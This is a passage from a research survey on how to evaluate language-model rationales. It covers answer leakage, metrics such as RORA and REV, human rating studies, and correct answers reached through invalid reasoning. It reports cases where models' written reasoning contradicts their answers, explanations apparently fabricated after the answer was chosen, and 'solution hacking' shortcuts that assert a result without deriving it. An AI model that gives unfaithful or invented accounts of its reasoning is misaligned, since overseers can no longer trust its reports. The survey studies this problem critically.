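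In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view of leakage, arguing that nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so a good measure of consistency should give the bare answer its highest score. They found that simulators without pretraining came closer to this ideal. On e-SNLI, seeing the model's answer improved a pretrained simulator's accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 55 points for one without pretraining. Presumably the pretrained simulator could already work out many answers from the question.

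They tried something similar with five people and 50 questions. To stop the participants from using what they knew, they shifted every letter by one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Seeing the model's answer produced a gain of 72 points with the shifted text and 52 with ordinary text. But Chan and colleagues concede that a bare answer is very little evidence of anyone's reasoning, and they recommend that research move beyond this kind of measure. That seems right, because although a rationale that doesn't support its answer is clearly flawed, it is very easy to write one that does.

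### How RORA removes leakage

RORA first trains a small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The model is too weak to reason, so it relies on words that give away the answer, and an attribution method identifies those words.

Another model then rewrites only those words to fit each possible answer. For example, a rationale that ends "The answer is True" also gets a version that ends "The answer is False", while the correct label stays the same. Finally, the evaluator trains on all the versions together, with a penalty for relying on anything whose relation to the answer changes between versions. It should learn to ignore the giveaway words. The score compares this evaluator, Φ, with another model, Θ, that sees only the question:

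RORA = average of [log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)]

Simply blanking out the giveaway words may leave clues that a model can learn to exploit. In English, a blank before a verb in an unexpected form often means that the missing word is a negation.

On StrategyQA, a dataset of true-or-false questions that need several facts, the human-written rationales scored 0.115. Adding "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" to them raised the score only to 0.119. Without the steps that remove leakage, the same addition raised the score from 0.121 to 0.673.

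RORA does not remove all label leakage. On ECQA, a vacuous rationale still scored a quarter as high as the human-written one. The results also depend on the settings, and too strong a penalty pushes every score towards zero. RORA also does not check whether a rationale is true.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

More recent work often makes copying less useful by changing what the simulator has to predict. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a judge sees a question and the model's answer, with or without an explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a changed follow-up question. If the model's explanation for keeping mushrooms in the refrigerator is that cold slows spoilage, a reader can guess its answer about fresh berries. The explanation "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" helps much less. *Not All Explanations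 Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar test and finds that more fluent wording does not necessarily make an explanation more useful for prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead avoids leakage by giving the simulator only features of the input.

Follow-up questions measure something broader than support. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but the explanation would be very useful to an auditor if accurate. In contrast, a rationale can fully support one answer without helping to predict the next, so a low score on follow-up questions is not evidence that support is missing.

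### When the steps lead to one answer and the model gives another

A model can argue well for an answer and then not give that answer, which is the opposite of leakage. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) reports clear cases of this from the Novel Operator Test, in which models evaluate chains of true-or-false operations.

Each problem defines an operator with a truth table. BLIF, for example, gives True only when its first input is True and its second is False. If A is True, B is False and C is True, then A BLIF B is True, and (A BLIF B) BLIF C is False. A problem's depth is its number of operations, from 1 to 10. Four of the nine operators are familiar (AND, OR, XOR and IF-THEN) and four have invented names. The ninth, ZENT, is XOR under an invented name, which separates the effect of a strange name from that of strange logic. Rao and colleagues tested five models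 on 50 problems for each operator at each depth.

At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, every step was correct and the last step gave True, but the model answered False. Ten of the errors involved ZENT, eight IF-THEN, eight DREM and five TARN (the last two are invented operator names). The model made 34 errors on a second set of 300 problems, and a program confirmed that they followed the same pattern. It made no errors on those 300 problems when the prompt made it look up each step in the truth table. The pattern also appeared in 17 of 19 errors on chains that mixed operators.

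Rao and colleagues then showed the 31 faulty chains to models in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly for all 31 and GPT-4o for 30. The chains were therefore clear enough to read, and they pointed to the right answer. Because a truth table settles what follows from what, this is unusually strong evidence that a sound rationale can fail to support the answer given.

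The experiment by Rao and colleagues is weaker evidence about how often this happens. Claude's accuracy recovered at depth 8, and GPT-4o made almost no errors between depths 6 and 10. Rao and colleagues call the failure structural because the error rate stayed around 6% at three levels of randomness in the model's word choice. But at the lowest level, only 46% of the original 31 errors recurred, so chance seems to play some part in which problems produce errors.

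The prompt may also have contributed to the errors. Its instruction was to answer with only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote out its working anyway. The prompt that eliminated the errors required both written working and the lookups, so the experiment does not show which change helped. Rao and colleagues also describe the chains as faithful, which is doubtful because a chain that contradicts the answer probably did not produce it.

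Similar mismatches occur in less artificial settings. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) finds some in transcripts of safety evaluations for every model and evaluation it covers. The rate was 17.0% for DeepSeek on one test. The count includes reasoning that is merely too thin to have produced the answer, as well as reasoning that contradicts it. Some models cut their reasoning short or abandoned it when the answer had to fit a restricted format.

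A mismatch can also occur when the answer is right. *Beg to Differ* (2025), which compares reasoning and answers across languages, reports mismatches among correct answers, mostly at rates of a few per cent. An accuracy score would miss these cases. *AutoRubric* (2025), which deals with models that also process images, uses a model judge to identify the conclusion of the reasoning and compare it with the stated answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that a mismatch is not always a mistake by the model. For instance, a model might notice an error in its draft and correct it in the answer.

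### Whether the last line is leakage

A derivation is incomplete unless it reaches its conclusion. The chain of thought about the cafeteria's apples ends with 3 + 6 = 9, so anyone can copy the 9 without following the sum. By Hase and colleagues' test, this is leakage, just like a bare "The answer is 9".

The two rationales differ in what comes before the last line. Without that line, a reader of the cafeteria rationale still knows that 3 apples are left and 6 more are on the way, which is enough to work out the answer. A vacuous rationale has only one sentence, so nothing is left once it is removed. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar distinction by scoring separately whether steps explain an answer and whether they reach it.

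The metrics treat a stated conclusion very differently:

| Measure | Effect of a last line that states the answer |
|---|---|
| Raw simulatability gain | Full credit, even if no reasons come before it |
| RQ | Full credit if the answer is right, but it counts against the rationale if the answer is wrong |
| LAS | The item joins the leaking group, where its gain still counts |
| REV | Little effect in principle, since the baseline already contains the answer |
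| RORA | Little effect, since the evaluator learns to ignore it |
| Follow-up questions | Little help, unless the same answer applies again |

Some researchers rely on the rationale's last line instead of discounting it. *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (2026) checks whether the label in a rationale matches the model's prediction. A simple program looks for the label in the concluding statement first, and if it finds no clear label, the rationale counts as misaligned. This check can catch contradictions like Claude's, but a rationale that only states the predicted label would pass, and a good argument that leaves its conclusion unstated could fail.

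The effect of adding a last line that states the answer also depends on the rationales. Adding "The answer is X" barely changed RQ on ECQA, where human-written rationales often state the answer already. It raised RQ from 0.138 to 0.406 on StrategyQA, where the human-written rationales list facts without a conclusion.

RORA could misjudge rationales for arithmetic problems, which its developers did not test. The 9 in 3 + 6 = 9 reveals the answer, but it is also the result of the reasoning. An evaluator that has learned to ignore the 9 would have to do the addition itself. If it could not, a good derivation might appear to offer no support.

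Anyone measuring support also has to decide where the rationale ends. If a simulator reads Claude's declared answer, "False", it can copy that answer, and the 31 faulty chains seem to support their answers. If the text stops after the seventh step, the simulator will predict "True", which exposes the mismatch.

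## How people rate rationales for new information and support

REV, LAS and RQ all use a trained model in place of a human reader. To check these metrics, researchers ask people, usually crowdworkers, to rate the same rationales. The main studies date from 2021 to 2023 and cover models that are now obsolete, but later work still builds on their questions.

### A questionnaire in two steps

Chen and colleagues took 230 ECQA questions and the four kinds of rationale they had scored with REV. Three crowdworkers saw each rationale with its question and answer, and first judged whether it justified the answer. Those who said yes then rated how much it added "beyond just reiterating what is stated in Question and Answer", from none (0) through little (1) and some (2) to enough (3). A rationale scored −1 if most of the crowdworkers said it did not justify the answer, and otherwise received their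 average rating.

Crowdworkers rated the human-written rationales highest, followed by those a model wrote for the gold label, those it wrote after its own answer, and those it wrote before answering. REV produced the same order, but LAS and RQ reversed the last two. Matching the crowdworkers' order for four items is a fairly weak test, and Chen and colleagues report no agreement figure for the crowdworkers.

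The scoring also combines new information and support into one number, so models with different weaknesses can get the same average. If half of a model's rationales score 3 and the other half score −1 for failing to support its answers, its average is 1. A model whose rationales all support its answers but add only a little information gets the same average.

Chen and colleagues also compared the metrics with existing human ratings of 250 GPT-3 rationales. Counting a REV score above zero as support matched people's judgments in 80% of cases. LAS was above zero for only 35% of the rationales and RQ for 23%, but these are not agreement rates, so they can't be compared directly with the 80%. Most LAS and RQ scores were exactly zero. These scores don't show whether the rationale was good or bad, because the simulator was either right both with and without it or wrong both times.

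### What GPT-3's explanations lacked

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) collected the GPT-3 ratings for *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, a later paper than the one that introduced RQ. For each of 250 CommonsenseQA questions and 250 natural language inference items, they gave GPT-3 between 8 and 24 examples with answers and explanations, then asked it to explain the new item's gold label. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-3's explanation to the human-written one in 79% of direct comparisons for CoS-E, 46% for ECQA and 41% for e-SNLI.

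To explain these preferences, Wiegreffe and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate each explanation on seven attributes. The crowdworkers first read the explanation alone and judged its grammar, its factuality, and whether it was general enough to judge without more context. Then they saw the question and gold label, and said whether the explanation gave facts, information or reasoning not stated in them. If it did, they said whether this new information was relevant to justifying the answer, and if so, whether there was not enough, enough or too much of it. For natural language inference, they answered the relevance question even when the explanation added nothing new. They rated the last attribute, overall acceptability, in a separate run.

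Wiegreffe and colleagues ask about new information before support, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' order, and this changes what the scores mean. The restatement "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" should get 0 from Chen and colleagues' crowdworkers, but under Wiegreffe and colleagues' method it would get a "no" for new information and no rating for support. The advice about paper bags should get −1 from Chen and colleagues' crowdworkers but a "yes" for new information from Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters, so the latter score includes irrelevant facts.

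The ratings run from −1 if every answer is "no" to 1 if every answer is "yes". The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Explanations | New information | Support | Acceptability | Agreement on new information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| CoS-E (human-written) | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.42 |
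| ECQA (human-written) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3, language inference | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| e-SNLI (human-written) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.14 |

A score of 0.1 means that about 55% of the answers were "yes", and 0.6 means about 80%. GPT-3's explanations were fluent and mostly true, scoring close to 1 for grammar and 0.7 to 0.8 for factuality, but they often added nothing. ECQA's lead may be somewhat inflated because its explanations also include reasons why the wrong options are wrong. The crowdworkers could not see those options, so any mention of them would look new.

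The 0.5 for support means that about three quarters of the answers were "yes", so a metric that always output "yes" would have agreed with people about three quarters of the time, compared with 80% for REV.

Wiegreffe and colleagues report overall agreement (alpha) of 0.48 for CommonsenseQA and 0.31 for language inference across all attributes. On new information alone, agreement was near or below zero for every set of explanations except CoS-E. One crowdworker's rating of a single explanation is therefore very weak evidence, though an average over 250 explanations may still be informative.

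Acceptability correlated only 0.05 with new information, compared with 0.31 with grammar and 0.22 with support. Ratings this noisy cannot correlate strongly with anything, so the low figure is weak evidence that people don't care whether an explanation tells them anything new. The correlation also pools all five sets, and ECQA's explanations had the most new information but low acceptability, perhaps because crowdworkers often found that they had too much information.

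Another of their experiments, however, suggests that people do value new information. They sampled four more GPT-3 explanations per question and trained a filter on acceptability ratings to pick the best of the five. For 156 CommonsenseQA questions, the filter picked a different explanation from GPT-3's default one. On those questions, ratings for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and ratings for support rose from 0.5 to 0.9, while ratings for grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8. Some of the gain may come from the sampled explanations being more varied to begin with.

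### Why GPT-3 was given the answer

In pilot studies, Wiegreffe and colleagues found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. Earlier researchers had avoided this by rating only explanations of correct answers, which may overestimate quality. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead always gave GPT-3 the gold label and told crowdworkers to pretend the label was right even if they disagreed.

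The ratings do not describe GPT-3 explaining its own answers. On its own, GPT-3 answered only 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, so about half of its explanations were for answers it would not have given. Crowdworkers rated these explanations just as acceptable as the others (0.5 each), but higher for new information (0.3 against 0.0) and lower for support (0.3 against 0.7). An acceptable explanation is therefore not evidence that GPT-3 would have chosen that answer.

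The ratings are even less informative about rationales written before an answer. A model without the gold label may reason towards a different option or none, so the 0.1 for new information is not an estimate for chains of thought. Chen and colleagues studied both kinds of rationale. People rated the gold-label rationales higher, but the way the researchers selected answers put the reasoning-first rationales at a disadvantage.

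Giving newer models the answer may not help them. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) finds that it does not generally improve their reasoning, and on GSM8K it lowered the quality of all four models' traces.

### What "justifies" means to someone who has the answer

Chen and colleagues set a low bar for support. They tell crowdworkers that an explanation supports the answer if it is "describing something related to the answer to the question", that the answer may be wrong, and that they should ignore logical mistakes. The mushroom restatement passes this test, and so does the claim that mushrooms keep in a refrigerator because it is dark. That claim might also get a high rating for added information. A "yes" means roughly that the text is about this answer rather than another one, whether or not it gives a good reason.

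A reader who has the answer can also fill in gaps without noticing. If the explanation is only that refrigerators are cold, someone who already stores mushrooms in one will supply the missing fact that cold slows spoilage. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) finds that people's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's output, even when its reasoning was flawed, and that missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. Asking crowdworkers to pretend that an answer is right probably has a similar effect. Human ratings of support are therefore likely to be too generous, and so is any metric that matches them.

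### Background knowledge in ECQA and CoS-E

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) reports both direct and less direct tests of whether crowdworkers found background knowledge and answer leakage in rationales. In the direct test, which came first, three crowdworkers saw 120 CommonsenseQA questions with the right answer and the human-written rationales from ECQA and CoS-E. They said which rationales, if any, gave background knowledge that would help someone answer. By majority vote, 85.8% of the ECQA rationales and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones did. They also judged that 83.3% of the ECQA rationales and 43.3% of the CoS-E ones leaked the answer. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (which corrects for chance), was 0.43 on background knowledge and 0.26 and 0.30 on leakage.

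A rationale can leak the answer and still add knowledge. For why a great cup of coffee is available in Mexico, one CoS-E rationale is that Mexico is among the largest coffee producers, which reveals the answer while also giving a reason for it.

In a less direct test of leakage, crowdworkers saw only the rationale and the options and tried to guess the answer. They succeeded for 78% of ECQA rationales and 43% of CoS-E ones. Agreement rose to 0.73, probably because guessing an answer is a much clearer task than judging whether a text "leaks".

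Sun and colleagues also wrote restatements of the question and answer, and asked people which they would give to someone who lacked the background, if either: the dataset's rationale or the restatement. For CoS-E, 92% of the judgments were "neither". For ECQA, 73% favoured the rationale, but 9% favoured the restatement, so some readers seem to like a short explanation even when it adds no information.

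The percentages for background knowledge depend heavily on the set-up. Sun and colleagues repeated the direct comparison on the same 120 questions but paired each human-written rationale with one from the model T5. The share of ECQA rationales with background knowledge fell from 85.8% to about 63%, and the share for CoS-E rose from 30% to about 46%. When one of the researchers sorted all 1,221 rationales in CoS-E's development set, only 11.6% had background knowledge. ECQA does better than CoS-E throughout, but the individual percentages are unreliable.

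People wrote the ECQA and CoS-E rationales, so the main figures describe those datasets, not model-written rationales. Only the repeat study tested a model, T5, which wrote rationales from the question and options without the gold label. Background knowledge appeared in 38% of its rationales when it was trained on CoS-E and 42% when it was trained on ECQA. T5 was a small model imitating its training data, so this result is weak evidence about later models.

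### Whether rationales help people answer

A more practical test is to hide the answer and see whether the rationale helps people find it. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had five crowdworkers answer each question, read a model's rationale, and answer again. They labeled a rationale "useful" if the majority answer went from wrong to right, "not useful" if the majority answer was wrong after reading, and "unsure" if it was right both times. GPT-3 wrote its rationales after choosing an answer.

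On StrategyQA, 20.3% of GPT-3's rationales were useful, 25.8% were not, and 53.9% were classed as unsure. The share of useful rationales is low partly because a rationale can only count as useful if people start with the wrong answer, which happened for at most 46% of the questions. GPT-3's rationales therefore corrected at least 44% of the wrong answers. On OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice dataset, 16.1% were useful, which is at least 23% of the wrong answers. The three categories don't show how many people the rationales misled, or therefore whether people did better overall. GPT-3 was right on only 60% of the StrategyQA questions, and a rationale that supports a wrong answer can easily mislead people.

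A rationale can also be useful without being true. One rationale that Joshi and colleagues classed as useful was about whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but it led people to the right answer, "yes".

Joshi and colleagues also had crowdworkers mark eight properties of each rationale, including novelty. Novelty alone was associated with slightly lower odds that a rationale was useful. Among pairs of properties, good grammar combined with a leaked answer raised the odds most, though the uncertainty was larger than the effect. Agreement on the novelty of GPT-3's rationales was only 0.12, about as poor as in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study. Agreement on the StrategyQA answers rose from 0.18 before reading GPT-3's rationales to 0.47 afterward.

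### Ratings of newer models

These studies found that rationales from GPT-3 and T5 added little new information. More recent human ratings mostly measure other qualities. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) scored rationales on 12 attributes, including whether they added "meaningful, relevant details". Correctness, plausibility and completeness best predicted people's preferences, and informativeness predicted them somewhat less well. But the highest-ranked models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, all from 2023 or earlier. Three of the researchers did the human scoring, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between them.

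Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested a 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek R1. They divided 100 people into four groups and showed each group a different kind of explanation for the same five questions and answers. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how well people understood the reasoning, R1's traces scored 3.46 and summaries of them scored 4.55. People also found the traces much more mentally demanding. The highest ratings mostly went to traces that a program built by extracting the relevant facts from the passage. Those traces add no facts the reader doesn't already have, so people rated them highly for clarity rather than new information.

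Other 2026 studies come closer to measuring whether explanations add information, but they don't settle the question. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) reports an average specificity of 3.46 out of 5 for model-written explanations and 2.29 for human-written ones, but a restatement can be specific too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 12 people ranked fact-checking explanations on helpfulness and non-redundancy, among other criteria. A ranking shows which explanation is least repetitive, but not whether any of them adds much. Preferences are also a poor guide to usefulness. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) finds that the formats people rated best for checking reasoning led people to flag correct reasoning as wrong most often.

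*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) has the most relevant rubric. It separates answers that contain at least one step not stated in the question from those that add only a restatement, a preamble or a remark about format. Two people labelled 150 answers without seeing each other's labels or those of a model judge. The rubric counts wrong steps as well as right ones, so it measures whether an answer contains reasoning, not how good the reasoning is.

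In none of these studies did people rate how much a current model's rationale adds beyond the question and answer, so it is unclear whether the shortage of new information persists. Current reasoning models write far more than GPT-3 did, and almost any long trace contains something that the question doesn't state. They would probably do well on Wiegreffe and colleagues' yes-or-no question, but mainly because of the length of their traces. Chen and colleagues' graded question would be more informative, particularly if raters applied it to separate passages of a trace.

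## Correct answers with invalid or false rationales

A right answer does not prove that the rationale for it is right, because errors can cancel out. For example, a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more ends up with 9. A model that writes 23 − 20 = 4 and then 4 + 6 = 9 gets the right answer because its first error adds an apple and its second removes one. The rationale is still invalid, since neither result follows from the numbers before it.

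Now suppose that the model misreads the question and writes that the cafeteria had 25 apples and used 22. It then calculates 25 − 22 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Each calculation follows from the numbers the model wrote down, but two of those numbers are wrong, so the rationale is valid but not sound. A grader can find an invalid step by reading the rationale alone, but to find a false premise, they have to compare the rationale with the question or, for claims about the world, with an outside source.

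Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales that accompanied correct answers and found flaws in only 2, but later studies of harder problems have found far more.

### Acceptable gaps

No rationale states every step. "3 + 6 = 9" leaves out the proof from the axioms of arithmetic, and the cafeteria solution leaves unstated that nobody stole any apples. If every omission made a rationale invalid, no rationale would be valid. A reasonable rule is to allow a gap if the intended reader could fill it with routine steps and facts they already accept, and if the missing step is not the one the question is about.

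Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, apply something like the second condition to solutions of hard science problems. They allow a solution to cite and apply an established theorem, but not to declare a formula "known" at the step where it should derive that formula. They also allow an approximation if the task permits it and the solution states and justifies it. Admitting to a gap does not excuse it, so they counted the required work as skipped in one solution that openly assumed a key inequality held in general.

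The same text can therefore be complete in one setting and incomplete in another. A cook can use "cold slows spoilage" as a premise, but a biology student cannot if the exam question is why cold slows spoilage.

### Explanations that fit the answer but not the facts

Ye and Durrett (2022) separated these properties in an early study, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. They called an explanation consistent if it entails the model's answer, which is a strict form of support, and factual if it agrees with the passage the model was given, whether or not it is true of the wider world.

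In one example, OpenAI's InstructGPT was asked how many chapters a manga artist's best-known series has. It wrote that the series has 64 chapters and answered 64. The explanation supports the answer, but the model took the number from a paragraph about a different series. In another example, the model correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then contradicted those dates by answering that Atzerodt was older.

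Ye and Durrett used 250 questions from each dataset. The synthetic questions were simple enough for a program to grade the explanations. A typical passage includes the facts that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and the question is who hangs out with a student. They graded by hand the explanations for questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs.

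| Model and questions | Order | Right answers | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, synthetic | Explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT, synthetic | Answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Explanation first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Answer first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| text-davinci-002, synthetic | Explanation first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
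| text-davinci-002, synthetic | Answer first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

On the synthetic questions, explanations written after the answer nearly always fit it but were less often factual. This is consistent with the model making up support for an answer it had already chosen.

Ye and Durrett also report how often factuality and correctness agreed, from which we can calculate how many right answers had false explanations. When InstructGPT explained first on the synthetic questions, about 24 of its 146 right answers (16%) had false explanations. The count was 4 of 215 (2%) for the stronger text-davinci-002, and 3 of 155 for InstructGPT on HotpotQA. Because false explanations mostly came with wrong answers, Ye and Durrett were able to raise InstructGPT's accuracy on the synthetic questions from 52.4% to 74.8% by going through its top five answers to each question and rejecting those with a false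 explanation.

### Checking every step by program

A program cannot reliably check reasoning in ordinary prose. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, got around this with iGSM, a dataset of artificial school mathematics problems. The program that generates each problem also keeps a complete record of how its quantities are related. ("Trace" is their word for a chain of thought.)

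In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The correct trace is:

- Ilea per manatee: 18
- Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
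- Salivary glands per manatee: 21
- Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
- Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

The dependency graph shows which quantities each of these is calculated from. For example, an arrow runs from "ilea per manatee" to "manatees per marsh" because the second is calculated from the first. The problem also mentions walruses in estuaries, but no path leads from them to the answer, so a correct solution leaves them out.

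The checker applies four tests. Every name in the trace must be defined earlier, every step must use exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes, the arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails the arithmetic test. Adding the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea fails the input test even though both numbers are 21.

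Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. They trained the main model only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, some harder than any in training.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
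| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column is a share of the correct answers, so the figure for 23 operations is 750 of 2,376. Training for twice as long barely changed the result.

Of those 750 traces, 384 (51%) passed every test of form and arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. In nearly all of these, a step used the wrong input. The final answer was usually still right by luck. In 234 traces, the wrong input or the result of the step happened to have the right value, and in 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In only 20 traces, a wrong value carried through to the end and still gave the right answer, as with the miscounted apples. One of these traces calculated a quantity as 15 instead of 6, but the answer depended only on the difference between that quantity and another that was always 5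 larger.

The 31.6% should be interpreted cautiously because zeros are common in iGSM. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time, so an error is unusually likely to leave the answer correct. Also, 352 of the 750 traces failed because the checker could not parse them. One of these used a capital U after defining only a lowercase u, which could be a slip in notation. Counting only the 384 traces that the checker could parse but that misuse the problem, the share is 16%.

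The checker is also too lenient because it tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. At 23 operations, 109 traces that the checker marked valid ended in wrong answers. Under the strict definition, a valid trace that starts from the true numbers must end in the right answer.

### Traces from other problems and scrambled traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In the swapped condition, each problem came with the right answer but a trace from an unrelated problem. In the shuffled condition, they randomly reordered all the word fragments across the first 10% or more of a trace's sentences and left the rest intact. None of these models produced any valid traces.

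| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The swapped model once correctly answered a question about a shark's bones after a trace about canned peas and chicken wings. It scored 81.7%, slightly lower than the model with no trace. Most of the problems behind that score are short, and these models can apparently solve short problems without writing a trace. On harder problems, the swapped model did about as well as always answering 0.

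The shuffled traces are better evidence that an invalid trace can be useful. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model got 74.9% of the 15-operation problems right, three times as many as with no trace. However, the later sentences were still readable, and the scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the whole trace, accuracy on these problems fell to 4.8%. A trace can therefore help even when part of it is unreadable, but these results don't show that its content is irrelevant.

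Even a valid trace is limited evidence about how a model works. The researchers who created iGSM had argued that their models plan ahead, since the models calculated only the quantities they needed. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that calculated everything. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the main model. When they kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, the main model sometimes still calculated what the original question required. It seems to avoid unnecessary steps largely because of its training examples.

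### From tiny models to large ones

Puduppully and colleagues note that a model may still have done useful reasoning internally when its trace is invalid. They did not test whether traces describe the process that produced the answer, and they say that extrapolating directly from their small models to the most capable ones is unwarranted.

That caution is right about the numbers. A model trained on only one kind of problem, in one rigid format, may fail outside its training range in ways that a large model would not. Researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* all acknowledged that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest ones. But there is also reason to expect the problem in large models. Puduppully and colleagues note that the published training methods for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 reward mainly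 correct answers, not valid steps. Their own model was trained only on valid traces, an advantage large models lack.

The pattern that right answers become weaker evidence of valid reasoning as problems get harder seems more likely to hold in large models than any exact percentage does. Confirming it requires studies of large models, and in the available ones, people or other models judge the reasoning instead of an exact checker.

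### Mismatches in both directions

ConceptARC is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside".

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* describes an experiment in which a model attempted 160 of these tasks three times each, and a model judge scored its understanding of the concept from the reasoning alone. In 38% of the 480 attempts, the score did not match the correctness of the answer. This figure includes both right answers from flawed reasoning, where accuracy overstates the model's understanding, and wrong answers from sound understanding, where accuracy understates it. It is therefore not the rate at which right answers had flawed reasoning.

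Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three reasoning models to produce a grid and state a rule, and people classified each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept) or incorrect. When the models received the grids as numbers, about 27% of the correct grids from both OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 19% of those from Claude Sonnet 4. The figure for people was about 7%, although about 19% of their rules could not be classified.

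The opposite mismatch became more important when the models received the grids as images. When o3 could also run Python code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of tasks but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. So on at least 10.8% of the tasks, it stated the intended rule but failed to apply it correctly.

An unintended rule can still be valid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to list the least frequent colours in order of their code numbers and take the second, which fits all the examples and gives the right grid. A few examples never logically imply a single rule, so the problem with Claude's rule is that it would probably fail on new puzzles of the same kind.

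More test grids make it easier to detect correct answers that rest on a wrong rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each and gave them to newer open models. The best model solved 63.5% of individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of tasks. A rule that works by coincidence should fail on at least one of ten grids, but so should the right rule if the model applies it carelessly. Someone would have to read the rules to tell which happened.

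### Shortcuts on hard science problems

Ren and colleagues looked for a similar problem in more advanced models. They define "solution hacking" as reaching the correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning a problem is meant to test. They ask whether the shortcut replaces an essential step, whether it avoids the skill being tested rather than using it differently, and whether the written reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that it is consistent with some of the conditions. They don't count an unusual method as a shortcut if experts would accept it.

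One problem was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The model got stuck on the forces, wrote that it recalled the "known fact" that the curve is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The answer was correct, but the model had not derived it.

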